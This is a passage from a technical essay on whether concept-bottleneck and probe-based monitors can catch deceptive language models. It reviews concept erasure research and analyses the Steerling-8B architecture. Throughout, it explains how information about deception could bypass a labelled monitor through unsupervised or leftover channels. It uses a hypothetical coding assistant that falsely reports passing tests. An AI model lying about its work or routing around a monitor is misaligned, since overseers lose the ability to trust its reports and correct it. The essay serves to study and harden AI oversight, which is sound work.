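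SIS comes closer to what a defender needs because it directly tests whether predictions use the unsupervised channel, but it is also an average. If one reply in 10,000 were deceptive, and the unsupervised channel changed the answer in every deceptive reply and in no honest one, SIS would be 99.99%. At that rate, a random test set of 1,000 replies would have a 90% chance of containing no deceptive replies.

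A defender could instead calculate the score only on replies known to be deceptive. If switching off the unlabelled channel changed none of 1,000 such replies, the true rate of change would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided that the test replies resembled those in real use. A changed reply would be harder to interpret, because a language model uses its unlabelled activations for grammar, facts and much else. Replacing all of them with an average would change most replies, whether or not the activations carried anything about deception. To detect a bypass, the test would have to change only the information about deception in the unlabelled channel.

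## Attempts to remove a concept from the unsupervised channel

Developers can also try to prevent a bypass by removing the concept from the unsupervised channel, either during training or by editing the activations afterwards. Several methods reduce the information there, some with little loss of accuracy, but it is much harder to show that none is left.

### Training the unlabelled layer to defeat a classifier

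Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added two parallel layers to the end of an ordinary language model, Llama 3 8B. The concept layer has one unit for each labelled concept, and the unlabelled layer carries whatever else the model needs to write text. A final linear layer reads both and computes the logits. The researchers were concerned that the final layer might rely so heavily on the unlabelled layer that the concept units would stop mattering. They therefore trained a linear classifier alongside the model as an adversary:

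1. The model processes a text, and the unlabelled layer produces its activations.
2. The classifier predicts the text's concept from those activations, and training adjusts its weights to reduce its errors.
3. Training also adjusts the unlabelled layer to make the classifier's predictions as even as possible. With four news topics, the ideal prediction is 25% for each.
4. Other loss terms train the concept units to match their labels and the whole model to predict the next token.
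5. After training, the developers discard the classifier.

The researchers tested detection by checking whether the most active concept unit matched the text's label. To test steering, they set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens with the model, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text fitted the chosen concept. If the setting had no effect, the success rate would be the chance rate in the last column.

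| Dataset and number of concepts | Detection, with / without adversary | Steering, with / without adversary | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 | 96.4% / 96.8% | 82% / 57% | 50% |
| Business reviews, 2 | 98.6% / 98.3% | 95% / 69% | 50% |
| News topics, 4 | 94.4% / 94.2% | 85% / 52% | 25% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 | 99.2% / 99.3% | 76% / 21% | 7% |

The adversary made almost no difference to detection but raised the success rate of steering by 25 to 55 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at detection could not have told the two models apart. Sun and colleagues describe steering without the adversary as close to random. That is fair for film reviews, but on news topics steering succeeded twice as often as chance even without the adversary.

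The steering results show that the concept units gained influence over the text, but not that the concept is gone from the unlabelled layer. The final layer adds the contributions of both layers, so a unit set to 100 may outweigh a copy of the concept in the unlabelled layer. A fresh probe could have checked for such a copy, but Sun and colleagues do not report running one on the cleaned layer. The evaluation of their chatbot, the application closest to a safety monitor, has the same gap. The chatbot detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy and followed 91% of steering attempts, but neither figure measures how much information about harm remains in the unlabelled layer.

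### What remained in image models

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, compared three ways of separating the two channels in image classifiers:

- **A covariance penalty** discourages linear correlation between the concepts and the unlabelled activations.
- **Whitening** rescales and rotates all the activations to remove their correlations.
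- **A mutual information penalty** also targets nonlinear dependence. A second network learns to predict the unlabelled activations from the concepts, and the penalty grows when it predicts real pairs better than shuffled ones.

After training, the researchers replaced the model's concept scores with either the true concepts or the concepts of a randomly chosen image. If the model still gives the right answer with another image's concepts, the information must have come through the unlabelled channel. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the only concept was which of 20 broad groups the object belonged to, and on bird images with a full concept list.

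| Method | CIFAR-100, true / random concepts | Birds, true / random concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No separation | 72% / 59% | 93% / 75% |
| Covariance penalty | 73% / 59% | 94% / 61% |
| Whitening | 68% / 59% | 96% / 60% |
| Mutual information penalty | 83% / 8% | 96% / 19% |
| Strict bottleneck | 20% / 1% | 99% / 2% |

The covariance penalty and whitening left CIFAR-100 accuracy with random concepts unchanged at 59%. Accuracy was 60% with the models' own concept scores, so their predictions hardly depended on the concepts. The mutual information penalty came close to full separation, reducing accuracy with random concepts to 8%. If the unlabelled channel were independent of the 20 groups, this accuracy would be at most 5%, because the model could predict the right group no more often than that.

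More information remained in the bird model. Under the same penalty, it was 19% accurate when given random concepts, compared with 2% for a strict bottleneck. Its accuracy also fell from 76% to 44% when the researchers randomized the unlabelled activations, although the concept list was supposed to make those activations unnecessary. Giving the model true concepts would not have revealed the problem, because whitening and the mutual information penalty both scored 96% on that test.

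The results were better for knee x-rays. With random concepts, the model trained with the mutual information penalty came within a percentage point of the strict bottleneck's accuracy, and randomizing its unlabelled activations barely changed its accuracy. The same method can therefore succeed on one dataset and leave a lot of concept information in the unsupervised channel on another, so a developer has to test each trained model.

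### Why a defeated classifier does not show absence

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) give the clearest evidence against trusting the training classifier. They trained small networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. During training, an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the network's internal vector, while the network learned to defeat it. The race labels were estimated from location and wording. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

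The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% in every case, which suggested that the attribute was gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier on the same vectors.

| Task and attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversarial training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
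| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For sentiment and race, the adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, while a fresh classifier with the same architecture and training data reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, a fresh classifier reached 59.7%. For gender, adversarial training removed only about a sixth of the original advantage over guessing.

One likely reason is that the network kept changing while the adversary trained. The network receives a training signal only through the adversary's current weights, so it can reduce its loss by moving the information to a direction those weights ignore, without deleting it. The adversary then has to find the information again. Its accuracy therefore reflects only what its current weights can detect, whereas a fresh probe can train for as long as necessary on fixed vectors.

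Elazar and Goldberg did not test this explanation directly, but they ruled out the possibility that the network had removed the signal only from the tweets it trained on. In that case, a fresh classifier should have failed on those tweets, but it still reached 58% to 64% accuracy. They also found that the tweets fresh classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words. They suggest that training had updated the vectors for these words too rarely to remove the signal.

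Stronger adversaries only partly helped. Using five adversaries at once reduced the fresh classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but using ten prevented the network from learning its main task. Making a single adversary larger did not help with race and sentiment. When the researchers made race correlate with sentiment in the training data, larger adversaries left more information behind than the standard one.

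These adversaries had a hidden layer, so they could detect some nonlinear patterns. Sun and colleagues used a linear classifier, which makes a fresh test of their unlabelled layer even more necessary.

### Linear erasure

Concept erasure avoids the contest between network and adversary by editing the activation vectors directly. The method called LEACE calculates the edit in one step. For a concept with two values, let δ be the difference between the average vectors of the two groups, m the overall average, and S the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the vectors vary together. If S has an inverse and w = S⁻¹δ, the edited vector is:

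r(h) = h − δ · [w · (h − m)] / [w · δ]

For δ, the difference between the two groups' averages, the fraction equals 1, so the edit subtracts all of δ and the averages become equal. Every entry of the edited vector then has zero covariance with the concept. *LEACE* proves that, of the many edits that achieve this, this one changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. The edit removes one dimension for a two-valued concept and at most k − 1 for a concept with k values.

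When the groups have equal average vectors, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under a convex loss, because its average loss on a group is at least its loss on that group's average vector. Unlike the evidence from a defeated adversary, this guarantee does not depend on how well anyone trained a classifier. The averages must be equal in the data where the monitor operates, not only in the sample used to calculate the edit.

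Even a linear score can remain useful for ranking. He and colleagues point out that equal averages do not force AUROC to 0.5. Suppose every honest reply scores 0, while deceptive replies score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but a random deceptive reply outranks a random honest one 90% of the time.

The guarantee also applies only to the population as a whole, not to groups within it. *LEACE* tested the method on BERT representations of short biographies. Afterward, linear classifiers could not predict gender better than chance, and accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of how differently the profession classifier treated men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose back to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited vectors. This measure compares men and women within the same profession, where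 their average vectors may still differ.

Nonlinear readers can recover much more, as they did from the celebrity photographs after such an edit. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without damaging other information, unless the developers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the vector could contain the concept in encrypted form. The paper also leaves open whether a network trained with linear erasure would learn to store the concept nonlinearly.

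### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

Newer methods try to make the edited vector statistically independent of the concept, so that no classifier could recover the concept from it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, attempt this in many small steps with a method called Obliviator. Each step reduces a measure of dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero only when the vector and the concept are independent. After each step, they train several kinds of nonlinear classifier and report the most accurate one. These classifiers still predicted race or gender 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods, but fell close to chance after Obliviator.

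Accuracy on the main task usually fell as erasure progressed. Erasing gender reduced profession accuracy less when the vectors came from larger language models than when they came from BERT. The loss was mild with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model when profession labels were available during erasure. The loss was larger when the attribute correlated with the task in the training sample.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) further reduced the amount of other information lost when a concept is removed. An encoder compresses the activation vector into a new vector z, and a decoder reconstructs the original from z and the concept label. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and any dependence between z and the concept. Because the decoder receives the label separately, z does not need to contain it but must keep everything else.

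On BERT's vectors for biographies, their method reduced gender prediction accuracy to about 56%, which is roughly chance because one gender is more common, while profession accuracy was about 74%. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator's profession accuracy was about 61% with profession labels and 56% without them. Much of Obliviator's loss in profession accuracy therefore came from its method and was not an unavoidable result of erasing gender.

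Simai and colleagues also prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together remove the concept and preserve everything else. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of the other content. Training on a finite sample may not achieve perfect reconstruction or perfect independence, so their results still depend on newly trained classifiers.

That assumption fits deception poorly. In the coding assistant example, whether the reply contradicts the test report depends on the contents of both. If the unsupervised channel holds both, a capable reader can compare them, much as in the XOR example. Complete erasure would have to remove at least one from the channel, even though the model may need both to continue the conversation sensibly.

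*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) likewise predicts that perfect erasure will remove some other information, and derives conditions on the data under which perfect erasure is possible. In practice, developers have to compromise between erasing the concept and keeping other information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) makes this choice explicit with a method called LEOPARD, in which developers set how many dimensions the edited vector keeps. The paper suggests limiting how much of the concept may remain readable, then keeping as many dimensions as that limit allows.

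### Erasing a concept to test whether the model uses it

Amnesic probing erases a concept to test whether a model behaves differently without it. The original version did this by repeatedly training a linear classifier and deleting the directions it used. *LEACE* repeated the experiment on BERT with both this method and its own, erasing each word's part of speech from one layer at a time.

The older method deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17. Even after the older method's deletions, a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always choosing the most common one. The older method had its largest effect on BERT's word predictions at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech therefore depended on the erasure method. The older method removed so many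 dimensions that much of the damage may have been unrelated to grammar.

Editing one layer can also miss copies of the concept elsewhere, for example at earlier token positions that later attention layers read from. *LEACE* therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the concept from the input to every layer. Because each edit changes the input to later layers, the procedure works from the first layer to the last and calculates each edit on activations that already reflect the previous ones. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte of text. SAL is an older linear eraser that does not adjust for correlations between dimensions.

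| Model | No erasure | Random directions erased | Parts of speech erased, LEACE | Parts of speech erased, SAL | Word-piece frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. *LEACE* treats this as strong evidence that language models rely on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. SAL would have suggested that erasing this information has a much larger effect, and the paper attributes the difference to the damage SAL does to other information.

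The figures for Pythia 12B suggest that LEACE also caused some damage of this kind. After erasure, the model's error was 3.20 bits, worse than the 2.66 bits of a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token. Losing information about grammar cannot explain an error that large, because a model with no information about the context could still predict from token frequencies. The later layers probably received combinations of activations that never occurred in training and responded to them badly. The random control does not rule this out, since erasing random directions may remove much less of the activations' normal variation.

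An experimenter can reduce this problem by changing the concept's value instead of erasing it. Simai and colleagues decode z twice, once with the label "toxic" and once with "non-toxic", and add only the difference to the original activation vector. Errors that both reconstructions share cancel out. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, this method cut the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.163 to 0.074 and slightly reduced fluency. Tripling the strength of the change cut toxicity to 0.018, but the text became much less fluent and less related to the prompt.

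### Changing one concept without changing others

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how selective such changes are. They generated about 383,000 sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area were known, and they could control how strongly two of these properties correlated. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small language models. These autoencoders rewrite each activation vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero.

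The features were well separated by the usual correlational measures. Most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. Probes for a single concept kept improving noticeably until they were given about ten features.

The separation did not carry over to steering. Mueller and colleagues increased the most influential feature for a concept and used probes on the final layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. They then divided the effect on the intended concept by the combined effect on values of unrelated concepts. The average ratio was 0.33 or lower in 11 of 12 comparisons, so the combined side effects were about three times the intended effect or more. A few features were much more selective.

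The effect of steering two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Mueller and colleagues take this to mean that the features act on separate subspaces. But each feature still changed several concepts, because later layers can respond to one subspace in more than one way. So even if an experimenter found a separate direction for deception in the unsupervised channel, steering along it might change other concepts too.

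The main steering experiments set features to five times their highest value in the training data, so unusual activations may account for some of the side effects. But even before any intervention, most methods in the study, including supervised probes, became worse at identifying two concepts when their correlation in the training data exceeded 0.5. If deceptive examples mostly concern one topic, an experimenter may remove or steer the topic and attribute the result to deception.

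### What a sound test combines

A test of the unsupervised channel should start by training new probes on the finished model. Testers would begin with a linear probe, then add products of pairs of activations as inputs, and then train neural networks of increasing size, scoring every probe on new conversations. The probes should also receive the supervised channel's score, as in conditional probing. The model built by Sun and colleagues would be convenient to test. Its final layer takes input only from the concept units and the unlabelled layer, so testers would know where to look for anything that affects the next token.

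Larger probes need a control task because they can learn almost any labelling. The testers could give each conversation topic an arbitrary label and train the same type of probe to predict it in new conversations on those topics. If the probe learns the arbitrary labels as easily as the deception labels, its success is weak evidence that the model represents deception. A failed probe also needs a check. Testers can add a known signal to the activations, gradually make it weaker or more nonlinear, and record when the probe stops detecting it.

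Testers then need an intervention to show that the model uses the information about deception in the unsupervised channel. They would change that information while holding the supervised score fixed, and compare the outputs. As a control, they would also need to make an unrelated change that disturbs the activations by the same amount, and measure the effects on topic, tone and other concepts. If only the change to the deception information alters the model's answer in the predicted way, that is good evidence of a bypass. If the answer stays the same, the testers should repeat the change across layers and token positions before concluding that the model does not use the information.

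## A language model built with labelled, discovered and leftover channels

Steerling-8B is a full-scale language model with separate channels. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs trained it from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens. Just before the output layer, the model divides its activation vector into a part for labelled concepts, a part for concepts it found during training, and a leftover part. A user can calculate exactly how much each part adds to any token's logit.

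Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and averages 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, have averages between 48.2% and 67.3%. It is therefore a working language model, but a weak one by current standards.

### Making the labels

There was too much text to label by hand, so Madsen and colleagues used language models. One model attached free-form tags to 44 million short passages, or chunks. The researchers clustered about 14 million distinct tags, discarded incoherent clusters, merged near-duplicates and had the model name the rest. They then trained a smaller model to assign labels and ran it on about 11 billion chunks. The final list has 33,732 labels, only eight of which concern alignment. About 33,600 describe content, 80 describe tone and 38 describe references to demographic groups.

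People seem to find most of the names meaningful. Nine annotators saw only a concept's most characteristic words, and in 55% of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognizable idea. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, annotators rated the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people 3.50. The study did not test whether the model's scores match the names.

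The labels work better for topics than for deception. The labelling model receives one chunk at a time, usually around 150 tokens of ordinary text or 256 of code. In the coding assistant example, only a test report elsewhere in the conversation shows that the reply is false. A label based on a single chunk can mark text about lying but will usually miss a lie of this kind.

### The three-part sum

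After 32 transformer layers, the model has an activation vector h with 4,096 entries at each position. One small network reads h and gives each labelled concept a score kᵢ between 0 and 1. Another gives a score uⱼ to each of 101,196 discovered concepts. Every concept also has its own learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, called its embedding. The model multiplies the embeddings by the scores and adds them up:

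k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ

û = Σ uⱼUⱼ

ε = h − k̂ − û

The output layer receives k̂ + û + ε. Because that layer is linear, the logit for a token y splits exactly:

logit(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Here k̂ is the supervised channel, and û and ε make up the unsupervised channel. The finished model keeps only the 32 highest labelled scores and the 128 highest discovered scores at each position, so a logit is the sum of at most 160 concept terms plus the leftover term.

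The discovered concepts get their names afterwards, from the tokens whose logits they raise most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling, broken Unicode and the word "you" in six languages. On a coherence scale from 0 to 1, most discovered concepts score around 0.20 to 0.30 and most labelled ones around 0.35 to 0.45. This naming method works best for concepts with their own vocabulary. It is less suited to a lie about test results, which has no distinctive vocabulary and whose most important token may be "Yes".

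Since ε is whatever remains, the three parts always add up to h, as Madsen and colleagues point out. In an ordinary run, the output layer therefore receives the same vector as it would if someone deleted the concept module. In this respect the module is more like an attached probe than a bottleneck. It affects the model through training, which sometimes removes or replaces one of the parts, and it affects the output when a user edits a part. An earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), was a true bottleneck because it passed only k̂ + û to the output layer.

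The embeddings of the 101,196 discovered concepts also overlap. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues store them as the product of two smaller matrices with an inner dimension of 256, so all of them, and every possible û, lie in the same 256-dimensional subspace. The labelled embeddings must overlap too, since 33,732 vectors cannot all be linearly independent in 4,096 dimensions. Different sets of scores can therefore produce the same sum, so we cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which concepts the model "really" used.

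### What each part of the training is for

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, a blank marker replaces some of the tokens, and the model learns to predict the originals. To write text, it starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills in one position at a time, beginning with the prediction it is most confident about. The main training loss measures errors in predicting the tokens replaced during training. With that loss alone, the model could put everything in ε and leave the concepts unused, so Madsen and colleagues added three more losses.

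The concept loss ties the labelled scores to their labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so training first combines the scores kₜ at the chunk's blanked positions t into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P(chunk) = 1 − Π (1 − kₜ)

This lets the model place the concept anywhere in the chunk. A single score of 0.63 gives P = 0.63, and so do a hundred scores of 0.01. A monitor that checks only for a high score at one token would miss the second pattern.

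The reconstruction loss keeps the leftover term small. It trains û to match what remains of h after subtracting the embeddings of the chunk's true labels. But the labels are incomplete, and when the labelling model misses a concept, nothing is subtracted for it, so û learns to reproduce it too. Even when the label is right, the subtraction removes only one vector, K, so any trace of the concept in other directions stays in the target for û.

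The independence loss discourages such duplication by penalizing covariance between k̂ and û. Covariance measures only linear dependence, so the loss can miss two signals that reveal a concept only in combination, as in the two-bit example. Madsen and colleagues argue that a linear measure is right because the output layer is linear. This argument is reasonable for dividing up a single logit, but not for a choice among many tokens, as the four-output example showed.

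The independence loss also compares û with the model's own labelled scores rather than the true labels, so the penalty is weakest when the monitor has failed. If the deception score is stuck near zero, it has almost no covariance with û, even if û perfectly encodes whether the model is lying. The loss would then penalize this encoding only to the extent that lying correlated with other labelled concepts.

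During pretraining, the independence loss also adjusts only the network that produces û, so it cannot remove anything from h. The parts k̂, û and ε must still add up to h, so anything removed from û moves into k̂ or ε. Since the loss does not change k̂, the information ends up in ε. Madsen and colleagues later added a second term that penalizes covariance between k̂ and ε.

In teacher forcing, training sometimes replaces the model's labelled scores with the true labels. This removes the incentive for leakage on those steps, as independent training does in a concept bottleneck. Training also drops ε at random, at a rate of 10% during pretraining and 30% afterwards, to discourage the model from relying on it too much.

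Teacher forcing has to end before the model is used, because nobody supplies true labels then. In Steerling-8B, its rate fell from 100% to 50% during pretraining and to zero during mid-training, a final run of 150 billion tokens. In a test on models with about 1.5 billion parameters, reducing the rate to zero during pretraining did not affect the benchmarks, but the concepts matched their names much less well. A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens the concept promotes, and the average rating was 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the rate stayed at 50%. The later reduction in Steerling-8B did not weaken the match in this way, but it left the labelled scores open to leakage for the rest of training. None of the four published interpretability metrics measures leakage.

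### What the metrics recorded

The table gives these metrics for Steerling-8B after pretraining, after mid-training, and after the instruction tuning that turned it into a chatbot.

| Metric | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
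| Match between concepts and names (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept loss of 0.002 provides little evidence that the model can detect any particular rare concept. It is an average over 33,732 labels, almost all of which are absent from any given chunk. On held-out text, the labelling model assigned about eight labels per chunk. If that is typical, giving every concept the same small probability in every chunk would already achieve a loss of about 0.0023.

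Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting labelled concepts in held-out text. This figure covers the whole library, in which eight labels concern alignment, so it could be this high even if the model detected all eight poorly. It also measures agreement with the automatic labels. A language model rated the relevance of labels assigned to held-out chunks at an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "moderately present".

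The independence loss stayed low for about two thirds of pretraining and then rose sharply, peaking at around 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two schedules that became harder at the same time. The share of blanked tokens had climbed towards 80%, which left the model little context, and teacher forcing had declined, so the output depended more on the model's own concept scores. They conclude that the labelled and discovered parts by then held overlapping information, which they had not seen in their small-scale tests.

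The loss fell by 19% during mid-training, reversing some of the rise, when Madsen and colleagues went back to blanking a uniformly random share of the tokens and added the penalty on ε. Instruction tuning then raised it to 2.863, above the pretraining peak, although the same losses still applied. The researchers are unsure why, but suggest that concepts differ more between a question and its answer than between neighbouring passages of ordinary text, which makes them harder to predict. Concept contribution and the match with names both improved over the same period, so a developer watching only those two measures would not have noticed the growing overlap.

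Madsen and colleagues also trained many smaller models and report that all four metrics improve with scale. Whether Steerling-8B's independence loss was better than expected depends on how they extrapolate from those models. A curve based only on the amount of computing predicted 2.16, and the actual value of 1.55 was better. A second curve, which treated model size and training data separately and fitted the small models more closely, predicted 0.62, so the actual value was about two and a half times the prediction. With unlimited computing, concept contribution approaches 1 on the first curve but levels off at about 0.86 on the second, so it is unclear whether the leftover term would fade away in a larger model.

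### What concept contribution counts as explained

Concept contribution is the figure most relevant to a bypass, because it is meant to show how much of each prediction comes from concepts. For a token y it is:

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

The discovered concepts count as explained, although no one chose them or checked them against labels. Suppose the labelled concepts add 2 to a logit, the discovered ones add 5 and the leftover term adds 1. Concept contribution is then 7/8, or 0.875, which is very close to the value for Steerling-8B after mid-training, but the labelled concepts supply only 2/8, or 0.25.

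Madsen and colleagues report only a combined figure for the labelled and discovered concepts, which averages 0.876. The announcement also gives only a combined figure, "over 84%". The labelled share could be anywhere from zero to 0.876, so the average sets no minimum on how much of the output a monitor of labelled concepts would cover.

The metric also considers one token at a time, whereas the model's choice depends on differences between tokens. The coding assistant's answer might have these logits:

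| Part | "Yes" | "No" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled concepts | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Discovered concepts | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Leftover term | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Logit | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Concept contribution is 0.875 for both tokens, but the preference for "Yes" comes entirely from the leftover term, which is 2 higher for "Yes" and makes it about 7.4 times as likely as "No". A more useful measure for monitoring would split the difference between the chosen token and its closest rivals into the same three parts, and report the labelled part separately.

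### Removing the leftover term

A developer could close one unlabelled route by removing ε. Madsen and colleagues tested this by training two models of about 1.5 billion parameters, one with ε and one without. The model without ε had a higher prediction loss throughout training. The drop on HellaSwag mentioned earlier, from about 0.36 to 0.31, comes from this comparison. Random guessing scores 0.25, so the model without ε lost nearly half of the advantage over chance.

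The model without ε had a concept contribution of exactly 1, because only concepts could contribute. Madsen and colleagues note that this does not make its decomposition any better, and they kept ε in Steerling-8B.

The announcement reports that removing ε from the finished 8-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results need not conflict, because Steerling-8B had ε for most of its training, and random dropping had prepared it to work without ε. The smaller model may have done worse because errors in its predictions could reach the transformer only through the two concept networks, which start out untrained.

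The announcement's result is good evidence that k̂ and û together contain most of what those benchmarks require. It does not separate the contribution of k̂ from that of û, and because it is an average, like SIS, it could miss reliance on ε in rare conversations.

### Weak steering and what it implies for the scores

If the model uses its concept embeddings to produce text, adding one to the activations should make the text express that concept. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. They added the embedding at several layers, generated 128 tokens, and had a language model score the text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and for quality. For comparison, they put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

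| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept in prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering the pretrained model produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was much worse. For roughly a third of the concepts, mainly less frequent ones, the concept's own score stayed near zero however strongly the researchers steered.

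That failure matters more for monitoring than the loss of quality does. The network that computes a concept's score and the embedding that the concept adds to the output have separate learned parameters, and nothing in the architecture makes them agree. Adding K to h at the last layer changes the logits by K · W_y whether or not the score changes. When the concept scores do not change, the added vector goes into ε. This creates an artificial bypass, in which the model's own direction for a concept affects the output while the concept's score stays low. Madsen and colleagues do not report whether the text expressed the concept in these cases, and the experiment does not show that the model bypasses the score without this intervention.

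They attribute this to pretraining, which never included added embeddings. They therefore included four short steering phases in mid-training, using about 400 million tokens with token-level labels. At positions that express a concept, they added its embedding and applied two new losses. One raises the concept's score at those positions, and the other raises the probability of words typical of the concept.

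The mid-trained model responds better, but only part of the improvement comes from the steering phases. In a shorter comparison, mid-training without these phases raised the concept score from 1.072 to 1.208, and adding them raised it to 1.244. They had a larger effect on quality, raising it from 0.989 to 1.139. In the same comparison, the target concept's score began to respond to a single added embedding.

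This training makes the score detect one known vector. A model may naturally represent deception along other directions, and the steering phases provide no evidence about those. An earlier evaluation, Nguyen's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (2026), has the same limit. It raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 over 100 concepts, while quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Both evaluations test whether adding a concept can influence the text, but a monitor needs a score that rises whenever the concept influences the text.

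### What happens before the concept module

The module reads h only after all 32 layers have finished. Together, k̂, û and ε contain everything that affects the current prediction, but the information that earlier layers move between positions doesn't pass through the module. Those layers could compare the test report with the planned reply and pass on only a preference for "Yes". The module would then split up that preference, and the labelled scores might show nothing beyond "software testing".

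For the same reason, deleting a concept from k̂ does not remove it from the model. The earlier layers can reintroduce it at the next step through û or ε, or by favouring different words. To account for this, the suppression method of Madsen and colleagues pushes the transformer's activations away from the concept as well as lowering the logits of related tokens.

They also had to restrict the second of these edits. Subtracting the embedding for academic publishing made words about publishing less likely, but it made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the embedding had been suppressing them. The method now leaves such words unchanged. An embedding can affect the output in ways that its name does not suggest.

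### Whether the attributed concepts determine the output

Soon after the release, a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* raised the concern that training the scores to match labels might make the model look interpretable even if the attributed concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. In another online discussion, a developer posting as adebayoj responded to a similar doubt by saying that the architecture and loss force the model to show which concept was responsible for a token.

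Exact additivity supports part of that answer. If a user halves a concept's score and keeps everything else fixed, the logit changes by exactly half of that concept's term. In this narrow sense, the concept has a causal effect on the logit. Changing an ordinary probe's score has no comparable effect.

But additivity would hold for any set of vectors. If someone chose an arbitrary vector v, gave it a name and wrote h as v + (h − v), the contributions to each logit would still add up exactly, and removing v would still have the predicted effect. Additivity therefore cannot show that the name is right or that the earlier layers used the concept to reach their result. For Steerling-8B, that evidence has to come from the training losses and the experiments. These support a role for the labelled and discovered concepts together, but leave the role of the labelled ones uncertain.

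The developer's safety test does not resolve this. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs reduced the share of harmful prompts that produced harmful output from 80% to 29% by making two edits to the concept scores. One suppressed the concepts active during a harmful reply, and the other replaced the model's scores with those of the sentence "I cannot help with that". The second edit shows that the scores can force a refusal, but not that the original scores revealed the harmful intent. The company says it has only begun to stress-test the method.

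The closest published equivalent to a fresh-probe test comes from the earlier design. Ismail and colleagues trained probes to detect the same concepts from the concept representation and from the residual one, and the concept representation gave the higher AUC at every model size. The residual representation could still contain much of the same concept information, since AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90, for example, would also fit this result. A conditional probe would be needed to measure what û and ε add once k̂ is known.

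Almost all of this evidence comes from Guide Labs, which has an interest in the result but is unusually open in its technical report about what went wrong. Outside accounts such as Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* explain the design and describe running the model, but no independent group appears to have published a test for leakage or bypass. The weights are public, so other researchers could measure the labelled share of each logit difference, or remove û while keeping k̂ and ε. They could also train a conditional probe for a chosen concept, which would need only 256 inputs for û.

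## Monitors attached to ordinary language models

Unlike Steerling-8B, most language models have no built-in labelled concepts. To monitor such a model, developers attach a probe after training, and the probe's score is then the only supervised channel.

### How developers build a probe

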